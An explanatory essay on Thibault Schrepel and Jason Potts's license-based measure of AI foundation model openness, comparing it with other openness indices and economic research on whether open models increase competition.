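# Thibault Schrepel and Jason Potts on measuring the openness of AI foundation models

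## The argument that licenses decide how much AI knowledge is shared

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses, such as writing software or summarizing documents. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. The firm that makes the model sets the terms on which others may use it. In *Measuring the openness of AI foundation models* (2025), the competition lawyer Thibault Schrepel and the economist Jason Potts argue that these terms regulate how much knowledge reaches other innovators, and that a measure of openness should reflect this effect. They built a scoring method on that basis and applied it to several prominent models. Their results differ from earlier rankings.

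Schrepel, of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, came to the subject from antitrust. In an earlier working paper, *Competition between AI Foundation Models* (2023), Schrepel and Alex Pentland described strong competition between model makers but warned that a few players could still freeze the ecosystem. Potts is Distinguished Professor of Economics at RMIT University in Melbourne and studies the institutions from which new technologies emerge. Before the joint paper, Potts contributed an essay, *Sources of Innovation in Generative AI*, to a 2024 symposium that Schrepel co-edited. The joint paper first circulated in 2024 in a working paper series at Sciences Po in Paris. The journal *Information & Communications Technology Law* published it online on 5 March 2025 and in its October 2025 issue.

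### Models, access and licenses

The core of a finished model is its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. To produce them, a developer needs training data, usually in enormous quantities, and code for preparing the data and running the training. Documentation records what the developer did, such as where the data came from and how the model performed in tests. A developer can release any of these components and keep the rest. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2025), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, describe the openness debate as being about making components of an AI system available for public inspection and modification. White, Haddad and colleagues (2024) observe that most generative models called "open" lack components that outsiders would need to understand them fully. An open-weight model is one whose weights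 anyone can download, whatever its license allows and whether or not the developer also releases data and code.

Developers can also offer a model through an API instead of a download. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user sends requests over the internet and receives outputs. Some APIs are free and others are billed per request. Developers keep more control over a model offered this way because they can change it, refuse a customer or shut the service down. Someone who has downloaded the weights keeps a working copy whatever the developer does next.

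A license sets out how others may distribute, use and repurpose a model, as the research institute Ai2 explains in its guidance for developers. Schrepel and Potts use the word more broadly, to cover terms of service and related documentation. In this sense, a model available only through an API has a license too, so they can put GPT-4 and Llama 3 on the same scale.

Licenses vary widely in what they permit. Permissive software licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, let anyone use, modify and redistribute the material, including commercially. Copyleft licenses grant similar freedoms but require derivative works to carry the same terms. Several AI developers have written their own licenses. In *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies*, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, calls the Llama 3 license "quasi-open-source" because users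 may run, modify and redistribute the model without charge, but must credit Meta prominently and may not use Llama materials to improve competing language models. In *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, the Open Source Initiative notes that the Llama 4 license bans use within the EU. It also notes that the DeepSeek and Grok licenses incorporate acceptable-use policies, which often sit on a separate web page and can change after a user has adopted the model. Many developers publish a model with no license, which leaves users to guess what they may do with it.

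It is also unsettled how firmly these documents bind. An open-source software license works because the code is copyrighted and the license grants rights in it. Models fit this scheme badly, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains. The Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a license framework for models, in May 2026 to address the mismatch. ICLE, citing Schrepel and Potts, says only that copyright could "theoretically" protect weights. If it does not, developers must rely on contracts, which bind the people who accepted the terms but not necessarily someone who gets the file from them.

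For such reasons, Weinberg (2024) argued in a comment to the US government that licenses should not, for now, be used as an easy test of whether a model is open. A research funder would be using such a test if it required an approved license and nothing else. Schrepel and Potts are interested in how license terms affect the movement of knowledge, and they do not propose this test. They draw on a theory that Potts had been developing for most of a decade.

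### The innovation commons

A commons is a resource that a community shares and governs by its own rules, such as a fishery or a grazing pasture. Economists long expected shared resources to be ruined unless they were privatized or run by the state. Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that communities often manage them well without either. Allen and Potts (2016) argue in *How innovation commons contribute to discovering and developing new technologies* that economists who study innovation have made a similar mistake. Since Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow's work around 1960, the standard account has been that markets produce too little new knowledge because competitors who paid nothing for a discovery can undercut the firm that made it. The standard remedies are intellectual property, which lets the discoverer exclude others, and public funding.

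Allen and Potts think this account starts too late. Before anyone has a discovery worth protecting, somebody has to find out what a new technology is good for, and the relevant information is scattered among many people. With civilian drones, one of their examples, one hobbyist might know that a certain motor fails in the cold, another that farmers would pay for pictures of their fields, and a third how to get permission to fly. Each piece is worth little until it is combined with the others, when it might be worth a great deal. Prices cannot bring the pieces together because there is no market yet, and a firm cannot tell whether the missing piece is held by its own staff or by someone outside. A group of enthusiasts who talk to one another may do better than a market or a firm.

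This group and its pool of information make up the innovation commons. In the book *Innovation Commons* (2019), Potts defines it as "a system of rules for cooperation to facilitate pooling of information", meant to maximize the chance of discovering an opportunity. In a review of the book, Bates gives the example of the Homebrew Computer Club, whose members included Steve Jobs. Allen and Potts point to hackerspaces, small workshops where people met to experiment with technologies such as 3D printing.

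The participants share because the opportunity is still uncertain. Nobody can yet tell whose information will matter, so each gives up little by contributing and may discover something that no one could have found alone. Participants may still be tempted to listen without contributing, or to take the best idea for themselves, so the pool needs rules. Potts says these rules have to solve problems of identity, cooperation, consent, monitoring, punishment and independence. In hackerspaces, Allen and Potts find clear boundaries around the group, rules made by the members, fairly flat hierarchies and a heavy reliance on reputation. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a handful of cases.

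An innovation commons is usually temporary. Once members find an opportunity in the knowledge they have pooled, the uncertainty that held the group together is gone, someone founds a company, and ordinary competition begins. Allen and Potts allow for an exception that is directly relevant to AI. People sometimes deliberately keep a technology in the commons to prevent a private owner from enclosing it and locking it into one path of development. Allen and Potts interpret the commitment of open-source programmers this way.

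The concept had widened by the time Potts applied it to foundation models. In *Social Welfare Gains from Innovation Commons*, Potts, Torrance and colleagues (2021) define innovation commons as repositories of freely accessible information and data related to innovation. This definition does not require a club or a boundary. They also find that many who develop such information at their own expense have private reasons to give it away, even to free riders. They call this finding somewhat counterintuitive and name major digital platform firms as an important exception.

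Schrepel and Potts use the term in a sense closer to the 2021 definition than to the earlier one. In 2016 the pooled resource was information about a technology, expressly distinguished from the technology itself. Schrepel, in *A New Measure For GenAI Competition*, an introduction to the joint working paper, counts code, weights and training data among the things that flow into the commons. Hobbyists in a hackerspace also govern their own pool, whereas the maker of a foundation model sets its terms, and makers such as Google and Meta belong to the class of firms that the 2021 paper singled out as the exception. Ostrom's findings about self-governing communities therefore support the AI argument less than the shared vocabulary suggests. The claim that scattered people discover uses that no single firm would find does carry over. Potts makes it for generative AI in the symposium essay, arguing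 that this is a general-purpose technology whose competitive dynamics depend heavily on the discovery of new uses.

### Licenses as a bottleneck

Schrepel calls licenses the "constitutional layer" of innovation in generative AI and gives two reasons, which correspond to two kinds of competition.

The first concerns horizontal competition, which is rivalry between firms at the same level, here the makers of foundation models. A newcomer can build on what others have worked out if they have published it and the license allows the newcomer to use it. Otherwise the newcomer has to pay to discover it again. Potts and colleagues state the general principle that freely available information reduces the investment the next advance requires. Licenses regulate which code, weights and data enter the commons, and for what purposes, so they affect how many rivals can appear and how quickly.

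Vertical competition depends on dealings between firms at different levels of a supply chain, in this case model makers and the companies that build products on their models. A company that sells a medical or legal application usually cannot train a foundation model, so it needs someone else's. The license determines whether the company can access the model, through an API or a download, and whether it may create and sell a modified version.

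In a passage of the 2024 working paper that ICLE quotes, Schrepel and Potts argue that a license brings in rent for the model maker and lets it control competition. Its terms also affect neighboring markets, such as the market for products with the model embedded in them. Schrepel and Potts then compare a license to an option, a right to pursue an opportunity later without any duty to do so. Suppose a user finds that a general model is unexpectedly good at reading damaged manuscripts. Depending on the license, the user may be able to build a business on the discovery, or the value may go to the model maker. This connects licenses to the theory of the commons, because people have less reason to look for new uses, or to tell others about them, if someone else will own what they find.

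The word "bottleneck" refers to one party's control over the terms under which knowledge passes to rivals and access passes to customers. According to Schrepel, competition agencies had overlooked this bottleneck. Research up to 2024 had concentrated on talent and the cost of compute (the processing power for training and running models) and had left out licenses, while the agencies were also investigating partnerships between AI companies.

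AI knowledge also spreads in ways other than licensing. In the symposium essay, Potts observes that it travels in publications, through universities, and with employees who change jobs or companies that change hands, and that some of it remains a trade secret or know-how that nobody has written down. Licenses don't control most of these channels. Permissive terms also can't share what a developer withholds, so a permissive license on a set of weights adds no training data to the commons if the developer keeps the data private. The argument is strongest where a developer has released something valuable, or opened an API to it, and the terms then decide who can learn from it.

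A single license clause can limit how much knowledge is shared. In a hypothetical case, a firm called Alder publishes the weights of a large model. Anyone may download them, modify them and sell products that run on them, but the license forbids using the model's outputs to train a rival model. Birch, a small lab, wants to build its own model that explains tax rules in plain language. The cheapest method would be to have Alder's model write 100,000 explanations, pay accountants to remove the bad ones, and train on the rest. Birch already has the weights and the technical means to do this, but because of the clause it must either commission the explanations from human writers, at far greater expense, or drop the project. If it drops the project, nobody finds out which explanations would have helped the new model and which would have misled it, so that knowledge doesn't reach the commons.

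Cedar, which sells accounting software, builds Alder's model into its product and is unaffected by the clause. The same license is open vertically but closed horizontally. Alder would get the highest score on a checklist that recorded only whether the weights were available. The Llama 3 license contains a real clause of this type, which bans using the model to improve competing models.

Schrepel also makes the stronger claim that open models generally stimulate innovation outside the organization that made them and, because outsiders can audit and fork them, "inherently address most antitrust concerns". Auditing a model means examining how it works and behaves, which could reveal, for example, that it steers users toward its maker's other products. Forking it means copying it and developing the copy independently of the original maker. If Alder imposed worse conditions on later versions,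 Cedar could carry on with a copy of the current one. Alder would then find it hard to use a strong position in one market to gain an advantage in another, which antitrust lawyers call leveraging. The claim depends on a license that permits forking. Cedar has that permission, but Birch is not allowed to train its own model on the output of Alder's, so even on this reasoning downloadable weights would not be enough to make Alder's model open in Schrepel and Potts's sense.

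## How Schrepel and Potts measure openness, and how other indices do it

If license terms decide who can learn from a model, a measure of openness has to account for them. In their abstract, Schrepel and Potts describe their paper as the first comprehensive evaluation of foundation model licenses as drivers of innovation commons, and say their method "extends beyond purely technical considerations". In his introduction, Schrepel says it also covers legal, economic and social dynamics, which he and Potts think current methods often miss. They place models on a spectrum instead of sorting them into open and closed. Neither the abstract nor the introduction gives the individual criteria, their weights or the scores, and neither does a summary by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a United Nations University report.

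Schrepel and Potts applied the method to five models prominent in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemini, the French company Mistral's 8x7B (usually called Mixtral) and version 6 of the image generator Midjourney. Anyone could download Llama 3 and Mixtral, while the other three ran only on their makers' servers. An index based on released components would put those three close together at the bottom because their makers released almost nothing, even though their terms of service can differ.

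The paper reports that its ranking differs significantly from existing ones, but that alone does not make it better. Finding out which ranking is better would require estimating how much other developers actually learned from each model and checking which ranking matched those estimates more closely.

### Other ways to measure openness

Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* divides existing approaches into gradients with several levels, scores built from many criteria, and binary tests. A scoring scheme from Radboud University in the Netherlands has run since July 2023, when Andreas Liesenfeld, Mark Dingemanse and a colleague began tracking chatbots whose makers called them open.

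Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, judge each system on 14 dimensions. Some concern what the developer has released, such as code, training data and weights, with separate entries for the base model and the version further trained as a chat assistant. Others concern documentation, such as a peer-reviewed paper or a datasheet about the training data. The license and API access each have their own entry. A dimension earns 1 point if open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed. All dimensions count equally, and each judgment links to public evidence that outsiders can contest.

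The study covered 40 text generators and 6 image generators. OLMo from Ai2, BloomZ from the BigScience research collaboration and AmberChat from LLM360 came close to full openness. For roughly the bottom third of the text generators, developers had released little besides the weights. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral were all in the lower ranks, although several advertised their models as open source.

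Open-washing means calling a model open while withholding important components or restricting their use. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse connect it with "release by blogpost", in which a company announces a model with a table of flattering benchmark results but no scientific paper. They compare open-washing to what happened to fair-trade coffee, a grassroots label that lost much of its force after multinationals adopted it and worked to weaken the standard. They also argue that open-washing makes it harder for small groups with truly open projects to find funding. Their survey supports the claim that companies overstate how open their models are, but it counts components and does not track funding.

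The Radboud team now publishes the European Open Source AI Index, which also covers code, audio and video models. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare openness to press freedom, which has political, legal and cultural sides that a country ranking has to combine. By late August 2026 the European index used 15 features. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, and the Swiss model Apertus ranked highest, Llama 3 was near the bottom, and the Lumo assistant from the Swiss company Proton came last.

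The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues proposed in 2024, assigns each model a class instead of a score. As Stinckwich and colleagues explain, an assessor checks how many of 17 components the developer has released, from the model's architecture to the training data and the research paper, and whether each has a suitably permissive license. The classes, from lowest to highest, are Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. Supporters prefer classes to a calculated index because a developer can see which components to release next to move up. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend the framework for deciding which AI systems count as digital public goods, which are open digital resources that serve the UN's development goals.

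The Open Source Initiative, which approves licenses for open-source software, published the Open Source AI Definition, a pass-or-fail test, in October 2024. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must provide the weights, the code that produced them and detailed information about the training data, though not necessarily the data themselves. The organization argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that weights are useful on their own but are not enough for people to exercise all four freedoms.

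Well-known models rarely meet this standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for the September 2026 edition of *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe that the definition requires. Half of the ten most-used models in the report have licenses that the Open Source Initiative approves, so a developer can choose an approved license and still fail the definition. The report's introduction describes a more complete release, in which a Swiss public consortium published a model's weights, data and training code. The sixteen releases therefore show what prominent developers choose to publish, which is less than developers can publish.

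The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure rather than permission to use a model. A company that published a full account of its training data but withheld the weights would raise its score without giving anyone the right to modify the model. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), members of the AI Alliance, a group that often advocates releasing weights, scored a median of 12 points higher than the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI and Google. However, closed developers disclosed more about how they enforce their usage policies.

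*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, whose authors include Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. When companies withhold this information, it stays out of the innovation commons no matter what the model's license allows.

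### Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B compared

Comparing the two downloadable models in the sample shows where a component checklist and a license reading give different results. The comparison is an illustration, not Schrepel and Potts's scoring.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found Llama 3 no different in openness from Llama 2. Meta shared scripts for running Llama 2 but not the source code, and described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Mistral did not share Mixtral's training data or training code either, but it released the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

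| | Llama 3 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloadable after an access request | Downloadable |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld |
| License | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 |
| Commercial use | Allowed, but services with more than 700 million users need separate permission | Allowed |
| Use to improve a competing model | Forbidden | Allowed |

Under a checklist of only weights, data and code, the two models would get nearly the same result, but their licenses differ greatly. Birch, the small lab in the earlier example, could train its own model on Mixtral's output but not on Llama 3's. The difference would hardly affect Cedar, which only builds a model into its accounting software. Neither developer would tell Birch how it had selected and cleaned its training data. The table covers only downloads, so a full assessment of Mixtral by Schrepel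 and Potts's criteria would also have to examine the conditions on Mistral's API.

The 700-million-user clause is harder to score. In remarks reproduced in ICLE's *Thibault Schrepel on AI competition*, Schrepel gives it as an example of how licenses "very much limit what you can do" with supposedly open models. But *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models themselves, reports that some members told each other such licenses are permissive in practice, because the commercial limits are far above what an individual or a typical business would ever reach.

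Both views can be correct. The clause affects only a handful of companies, but they are among those with enough customers and money to challenge Meta. An assessor who counted the affected users would give the clause almost no weight, while one interested in competition might give it a lot. Scoring it requires a judgment about markets, which is harder for outsiders to check than whether a developer has released its training data.

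License terms also change between versions, so a score for the Llama 3 license would need revision before it applied to Llama 4. According to *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), Meta kept the threshold for Llama 4 and requires anyone who distributes a model made with Llama materials or outputs to start the model's name with "Llama".

How open Mixtral appears depends heavily on the measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a popular chatbot ranking, classifies models by license name, so Apache 2.0 models count as open source and Llama 3 as open weights. In *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, reviewers decided that Mixtral did not meet the Open Source AI Definition because Mistral had not released its data pre-processing code under an approved license. On the original Radboud leaderboard, which the team no longer updates,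 the chat version of Mixtral had 4 points out of 14 and the chat version of Llama 3 had 2.5, with one point of the difference due to the license.

### Whether the older indices are purely technical

Some existing methods also examine licenses, so the claim in Schrepel's introduction that they "focus solely on technical aspects" is too strong. One criterion in the European Open Source AI Index is whether approved licenses cover the whole project, including the data sources and the training code. The Model Openness Framework requires an open license for every component. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared individual clauses. They noted that BloomZ's license requires users to disclose that a machine wrote the text, whereas Llama 2's only forbids them to claim that a human did, which is a much weaker requirement.

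It is more accurate to make the narrower claim that these schemes mostly check whether a license meets an accepted standard of openness and don't assess how its clauses affect competition. A ban on harmful uses and a ban on training rival models both keep a license off the Open Source Initiative's approved list, but only the second protects the developer from competition.

Some other schemes look more closely at what licenses permit. *Model Pipeline*, a website that classifies the components of language models, gives a license up to five points, one for each type of permission. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* scores six items from 0 to 3 and converts the total to a 100-point scale. For the weights' license, it distinguishes between terms that forbid commercial use, terms that require attribution, and terms with no meaningful limitations. It also gives a closed model two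 of the three points for access if customers can use it through an API. Like Schrepel and Potts, Artificial Analysis can therefore rank closed and downloadable models together. But it does not score whether a rival may learn from the model's output, which is central to the theory of the innovation commons.

### Whether licenses are a good proxy

Weinberg argues against using licenses as an easy test of an AI model's openness. Licenses are a workable proxy for the openness of software and journal articles, in Weinberg's view, because each is a fairly discrete thing and the licenses are mature and widely used. Weinberg considers AI models more like open-source hardware. A hardware project can include the device, its design files, instructions and software, all packaged separately and with different legal protection. Even the established hardware licenses leave gray areas about what they control.

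This is most a problem for anyone who treats the name of a license as proof of openness. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse similarly ask what would stop a company from releasing only its weights, the least informative part of a model, under an approved license and claiming credit for open source. Schrepel and Potts say that their method goes beyond technical considerations, which implies that it still includes them. If so, a permissive license on weights alone should not receive a full score.

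The objection also applies to how licenses work in practice. If copyright does not protect weights, a clause may restrict less than its wording suggests, and a score based on the wording would underestimate how much knowledge reaches others. Users may also ignore the terms. The Open Source Initiative study of models labeled "open" leaves for future work whether restrictions pass correctly from a model to its derivatives or whether people disregard them. Until someone has measured this, a license score describes what the developer permits, which may differ from what others do. Many models have no license, so an assessor has no terms to score for them.

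### Whether openness fits on one scale

Paris and colleagues (2025), whose work Stinckwich and colleagues summarize, identified 98 concepts of openness across fields and grouped them under interactivity, freedom and inclusiveness. They argue that the concept of openness used in software rests on assumptions that do not fully apply to AI. A total score depends more on the weight given to each kind of openness when there are more kinds to count.

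On the old Radboud leaderboard, for example, Mixtral and Llama 3.1, the successor to Llama 3, each had 4 points. Mixtral earned a full point for its license. Llama 3.1 earned nothing for its license but made up the difference elsewhere, including a full point for its packaging and partial credit for its code. A startup choosing a model to build a business on would not consider the two equally open. If the license counted double, Mixtral would lead 5 points to 4.

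Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that other weights are possible and predict that companies will lobby for the dimensions that are easiest to satisfy. *MusGO* (2025), which adapts their approach to 16 music-generating models, separates essential features from desirable ones and uses its total score only to rank the models. The European Open Source AI Index team takes this as a sign that criteria may need different weights in different fields.

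Nobel and colleagues argue that opening a component can serve some goals while undermining others, so a higher total openness score is not always an improvement. A survey by Stinckwich and colleagues provides weak evidence for this, since it had only 37 respondents. Those who rated "open source" as more important for a digital public good tended to rate public benefit lower.

Schrepel and Potts can partly justify their weights because they measure openness for a particular purpose. They can argue that a component or clause should count for as much as it adds to the innovation commons, while a general-purpose index has no such basis for its weights. But a single position on a spectrum still averages the vertical and horizontal openness of a license like Llama 3's, which is largely open vertically but restrictive horizontally. Separate scores would show this difference.

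## Whether open models make AI markets more competitive

Schrepel and Potts score licenses because they expect openness to produce competition. Schrepel makes the fullest case for that expectation in an earlier work, *The Fight for Open Source in Generative AI* (2024). He argues that a consumer product such as ChatGPT has to pass two stages. It must first become good enough that users are not badly disappointed. It then needs increasing returns, meaning that each gain in users makes the next one easier. Users bring revenue, which pays for computing power, exclusive data and good engineers. Other companies start making compatible products. All of this improves the product and attracts more users.

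### Reaching quality and gaining users

Open models help most at the first stage, because a newcomer who starts from released weights avoids most of the cost of training. Schrepel and Pentland report that Google spent about $20 million to train its PaLM model from scratch. A group at Berkeley instead built its chatbot Koala on Meta's LLaMA, using a small set of high-quality data, and got results that Schrepel and Pentland considered competitive with ChatGPT's. They also expected new techniques to make very large datasets less important. But open models don't give rivals access to unique data, such as the YouTube transcripts and comments that Google can train on and keep everyone else from using.

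At the second stage, Schrepel and Pentland expect increasing returns to be strongest for general models that anyone can use. They expect weaker returns for models tuned to one industry, because experience with court decisions doesn't help a model sell sporting goods, and the weakest for models tuned to one person or company. Even for general models, they expect the advantage to level off, because the ten-millionth user improves the model less than the first did, so smaller rivals may eventually reach similar quality.

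Before that happens, however, Schrepel and Pentland expect the larger firms to improve faster and become dominant, and they warn that these firms might stay dominant even without better models. Their optimism rests on a comparison with search and social media, where the companies that came to dominate did not face open competitors from the start. In the 2024 essay, Schrepel also cites a leaked memo in which someone at Google named open source as a key reason the company could not win the race. He considers Google's fear healthy because it forces the company to innovate. The memo is better evidence of what someone at Google expected in 2023 than of what open models went on to do.

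### Forks and audits as a restraint

Forking could restrain a firm that has already become dominant. Suppose Alder, the model maker in the earlier example, charges Cedar $100,000 a month to host its model, and Cedar could run its own copy on rented servers for $120,000 a month. Alder can raise its price by at most a fifth before Cedar is better off leaving. The threat of leaving can restrain Alder even if no customer leaves, so a small number of forks would not prove that the restraint is weak.

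It weakens with time, because a forked copy gets no better unless someone pays to train it further, and Cedar's customers will compare it with newer models. Programmers who fork ordinary software have the source code and can develop it much as its original makers would, whereas someone who has a model's weights but no training data or training code can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that even if Meta publishes its weights, it keeps the computing resources and so controls how it trains later versions.

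An audit could expose favoritism toward Alder's other products, and it is more dependable when the researcher has the weights. Schrepel's essay also describes models available only through an API as easy to audit, but the developer of such a model can block a test or alter the model halfway through. A researcher cannot learn from the weights what instructions, search results or advertising Alder adds in its own app, where it could easily introduce favoritism.

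### Assets that stay with the incumbent

Azoulay and colleagues reject the assumption that openness will necessarily bring new entrants and competition. They use the economist David Teece's 1986 framework, in which an innovator's profits depend on control over both the knowledge itself and complementary assets. These assets are whatever else a firm needs to turn the knowledge into something customers will pay for. A firm that publishes a model gives up some control over the knowledge but keeps all its control over the complementary assets.

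Schrepel and Potts list six such assets for foundation models: computing infrastructure for training, capacity to serve a model to users, safety and governance procedures, influence over benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback. One of their historical parallels is synthetic insulin. The patents on its formulation expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

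They also examine the leak of Meta's LLaMA as an accidental test of openness. In early 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted the model's weights on the forum 4chan. New models based on LLaMA appeared within weeks. By the end of the year, 30% of the language models introduced by startups and academic groups descended from it. Meanwhile, customers kept adopting the proprietary models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

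The leak supports Schrepel's claim that open models stimulate innovation outside the organization that made them. It gives much less support to the claim that they threaten the leading firms, although a year is a short time to judge by. It is also impossible to know how many of the new models would have been built anyway, using a different base model. The leak fits poorly with a theory centered on licenses, because the file reached people who had no permission from Meta. Academic groups may accept the legal risk of using it more readily than a company with a product to sell.

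Schrepel and Pentland also list exclusive data and an existing user base as advantages, so the disagreement with them is narrower than it first appears. Azoulay and colleagues expect such advantages to last longer. They expect startups to compete mainly in applications, with a few large firms controlling the models underneath. They see the best hope for open models in a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken the others. Meta was their candidate, though they doubted that it would keep doing this. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta released its frontier model Muse Wonder as a closed model in October 2026 and published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, three days later.

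### How an open incumbent can keep its customers

Openness can even help an incumbent keep customers. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues analyze a market with three firms over two periods. An incumbent sells access to a foundation model, a deployer builds an application on it, and an entrant offers a competing model in the second period.

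Alder begins by setting a fee per unit of use and a level of openness, η, a single number that combines access to weights, documentation, tools and license terms. Cedar then decides how much to invest in adapting the model. If Q₁ is the quality of Cedar's application in the first period and c is a constant, adaptation costs Cedar

cQ₁² / (1 + η₁).

Greater openness lowers this cost, so Cedar builds a better application and its customers use it more.

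In the second period Cedar can stay with Alder or switch to Dogwood, and two kinds of knowledge affect its choice. The tools and technical information that Alder published also make Dogwood's model easier to adapt, and they divide the cost of switching by 1 + η₁. Cedar's staff have meanwhile learned where Alder's model fails and how to test it. This experience is useful only if Cedar stays, and it divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ₁, where k is the strength of the learning. Xu and colleagues call this the data flywheel. Both model makers charge the same low fee in the second period and are fully open, so Cedar stays if

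kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

Alder therefore has two ways to keep Cedar. It can be less open, which makes Dogwood's model harder to adopt, or it can charge less at the start, so that Cedar uses the model more and learns more about it. It can also give up on keeping Cedar and charge as much as possible while it has no rival. Xu and colleagues call these strategies Defend, Dominate and Harvest. The table applies their formulas to the values used in one of their illustrations, in which Cedar earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, openness runs from 0 to 1.5, and c is 1.

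| Learning (k) | Most profitable strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Application quality, first and second period | Cedar's second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13, 14.06 | Dogwood |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67, 7.50 | Alder |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42, 13.55 | Alder |

Alder is almost equally open under Harvest and Dominate, but Cedar switches to the rival in one case and stays in the other. An observer who knew only how open Alder was could not tell whether Cedar would switch. This is a problem for any openness index used to measure competition, including one based on licenses, since license terms are part of η.

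Requiring Alder to be fully open also has mixed effects. When k is 0.20, the requirement nearly doubles the quality of Cedar's application in both periods. When k is 0.26, Alder can no longer keep Cedar, so it has no reason to charge a low fee and raises the fee to 2.5. First-period quality falls from 5.42 to 3.13, and second-period quality rises only from 13.55 to 14.06. Total welfare, the sum of the firms' profits and the benefit for users, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call such a loss an openness trap. The requirement does no harm in most of the range they analyze. With these values, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the upper end of that range.

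These results rest on the strong assumptions that the two models are equally capable before anyone adapts them, that there is one deployer, that it plans only one period ahead, and that Dogwood enters the market whatever Alder does. In an extension where entry is costly, requiring openness can raise welfare by bringing in a rival that would otherwise have stayed out. If Cedar can reuse its experience with Dogwood's model, the trap can disappear. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring k by giving matched tasks to teams with different amounts of experience, but the values in their figures are illustrative.

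### Why firms release open models

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, use data on real releases to study what firms gain from openness. They collected monthly figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on how many developers built on each of 95 open models between July 2023 and October 2025. The models came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. Jamison and Yu scored each model 0, 0.5 or 1 for the openness of its weights, license, data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference (running the model), then averaged the six scores.

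Jamison and Yu's economic model has two stages. Owners first choose how open to make an AI model, and developers then choose which one to build on. An owner gains immediately if more developers adopt its model, for example by selling them related services. It can also gain later by using what it learns from those developers' work to improve its next model. In Xu and colleagues' account, the customer learns instead. Jamison and Yu estimate that having 100 more developers is associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

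They find that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost in the same period. They conclude that firms are mainly investing in future models and future market share. They find a clear short-term gain for only one of the four major owners they compare, Qwen.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Jamison and Yu cannot observe what openness costs a firm, so they estimate the costs that best explain firms' choices. They assume that each new adopter is worth 2.5 in their model's units, but when they later estimate that value from the data, they get 0.03, and repeating the procedure with 0.03 gives unstable results. Their equation also includes only two kinds of benefit. If Meta released a model to attract researchers or to hurt a rival, which Azoulay and colleagues consider plausible motives, that benefit would be counted as one of the two.

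Jamison and Yu studied only rivalry among open models and did not include the entry of new firms, so their results offer little direct evidence on whether openness increases competition. One finding is still discouraging for Schrepel's argument. Openness attracts developers to weaker models, but the effect shrinks as quality rises and turns negative at about 0.43 on a scale where the best model in the sample scored 0.575. If the estimate is right, the firms best placed to challenge the closed leaders gain the fewest adopters from being open. A firm that opened its models to win developers might have reason to close them once it caught up, although Jamison and Yu do not show that this happens.

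### Capability, prices and market shares in 2026

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were close behind the closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In September Mozilla put the average lag at about four months. It found that both kinds of model could do tasks of under eight hours, but closed models had an advantage on longer ones.

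These figures depend on which tests are used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap with one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. They still think recent open models can do much of the coding and agent work behind Anthropic's growth, and they describe a widespread worry that cheap substitutes will destroy the leading labs' profits.

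Patience argues that open-weight models do not need to win market share to set the price. Cedar's threat to leave follows the same logic, since a substitute can hold prices down without selling much itself. Usage data from Vercel, whose gateway connects software developers to many different models, fit this argument only partly. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in August 2026 but received only 14% of estimated spending. Customers therefore paid about eight times as much per token for closed models, so many of them evidently did not regard the two as interchangeable, at least for some tasks.

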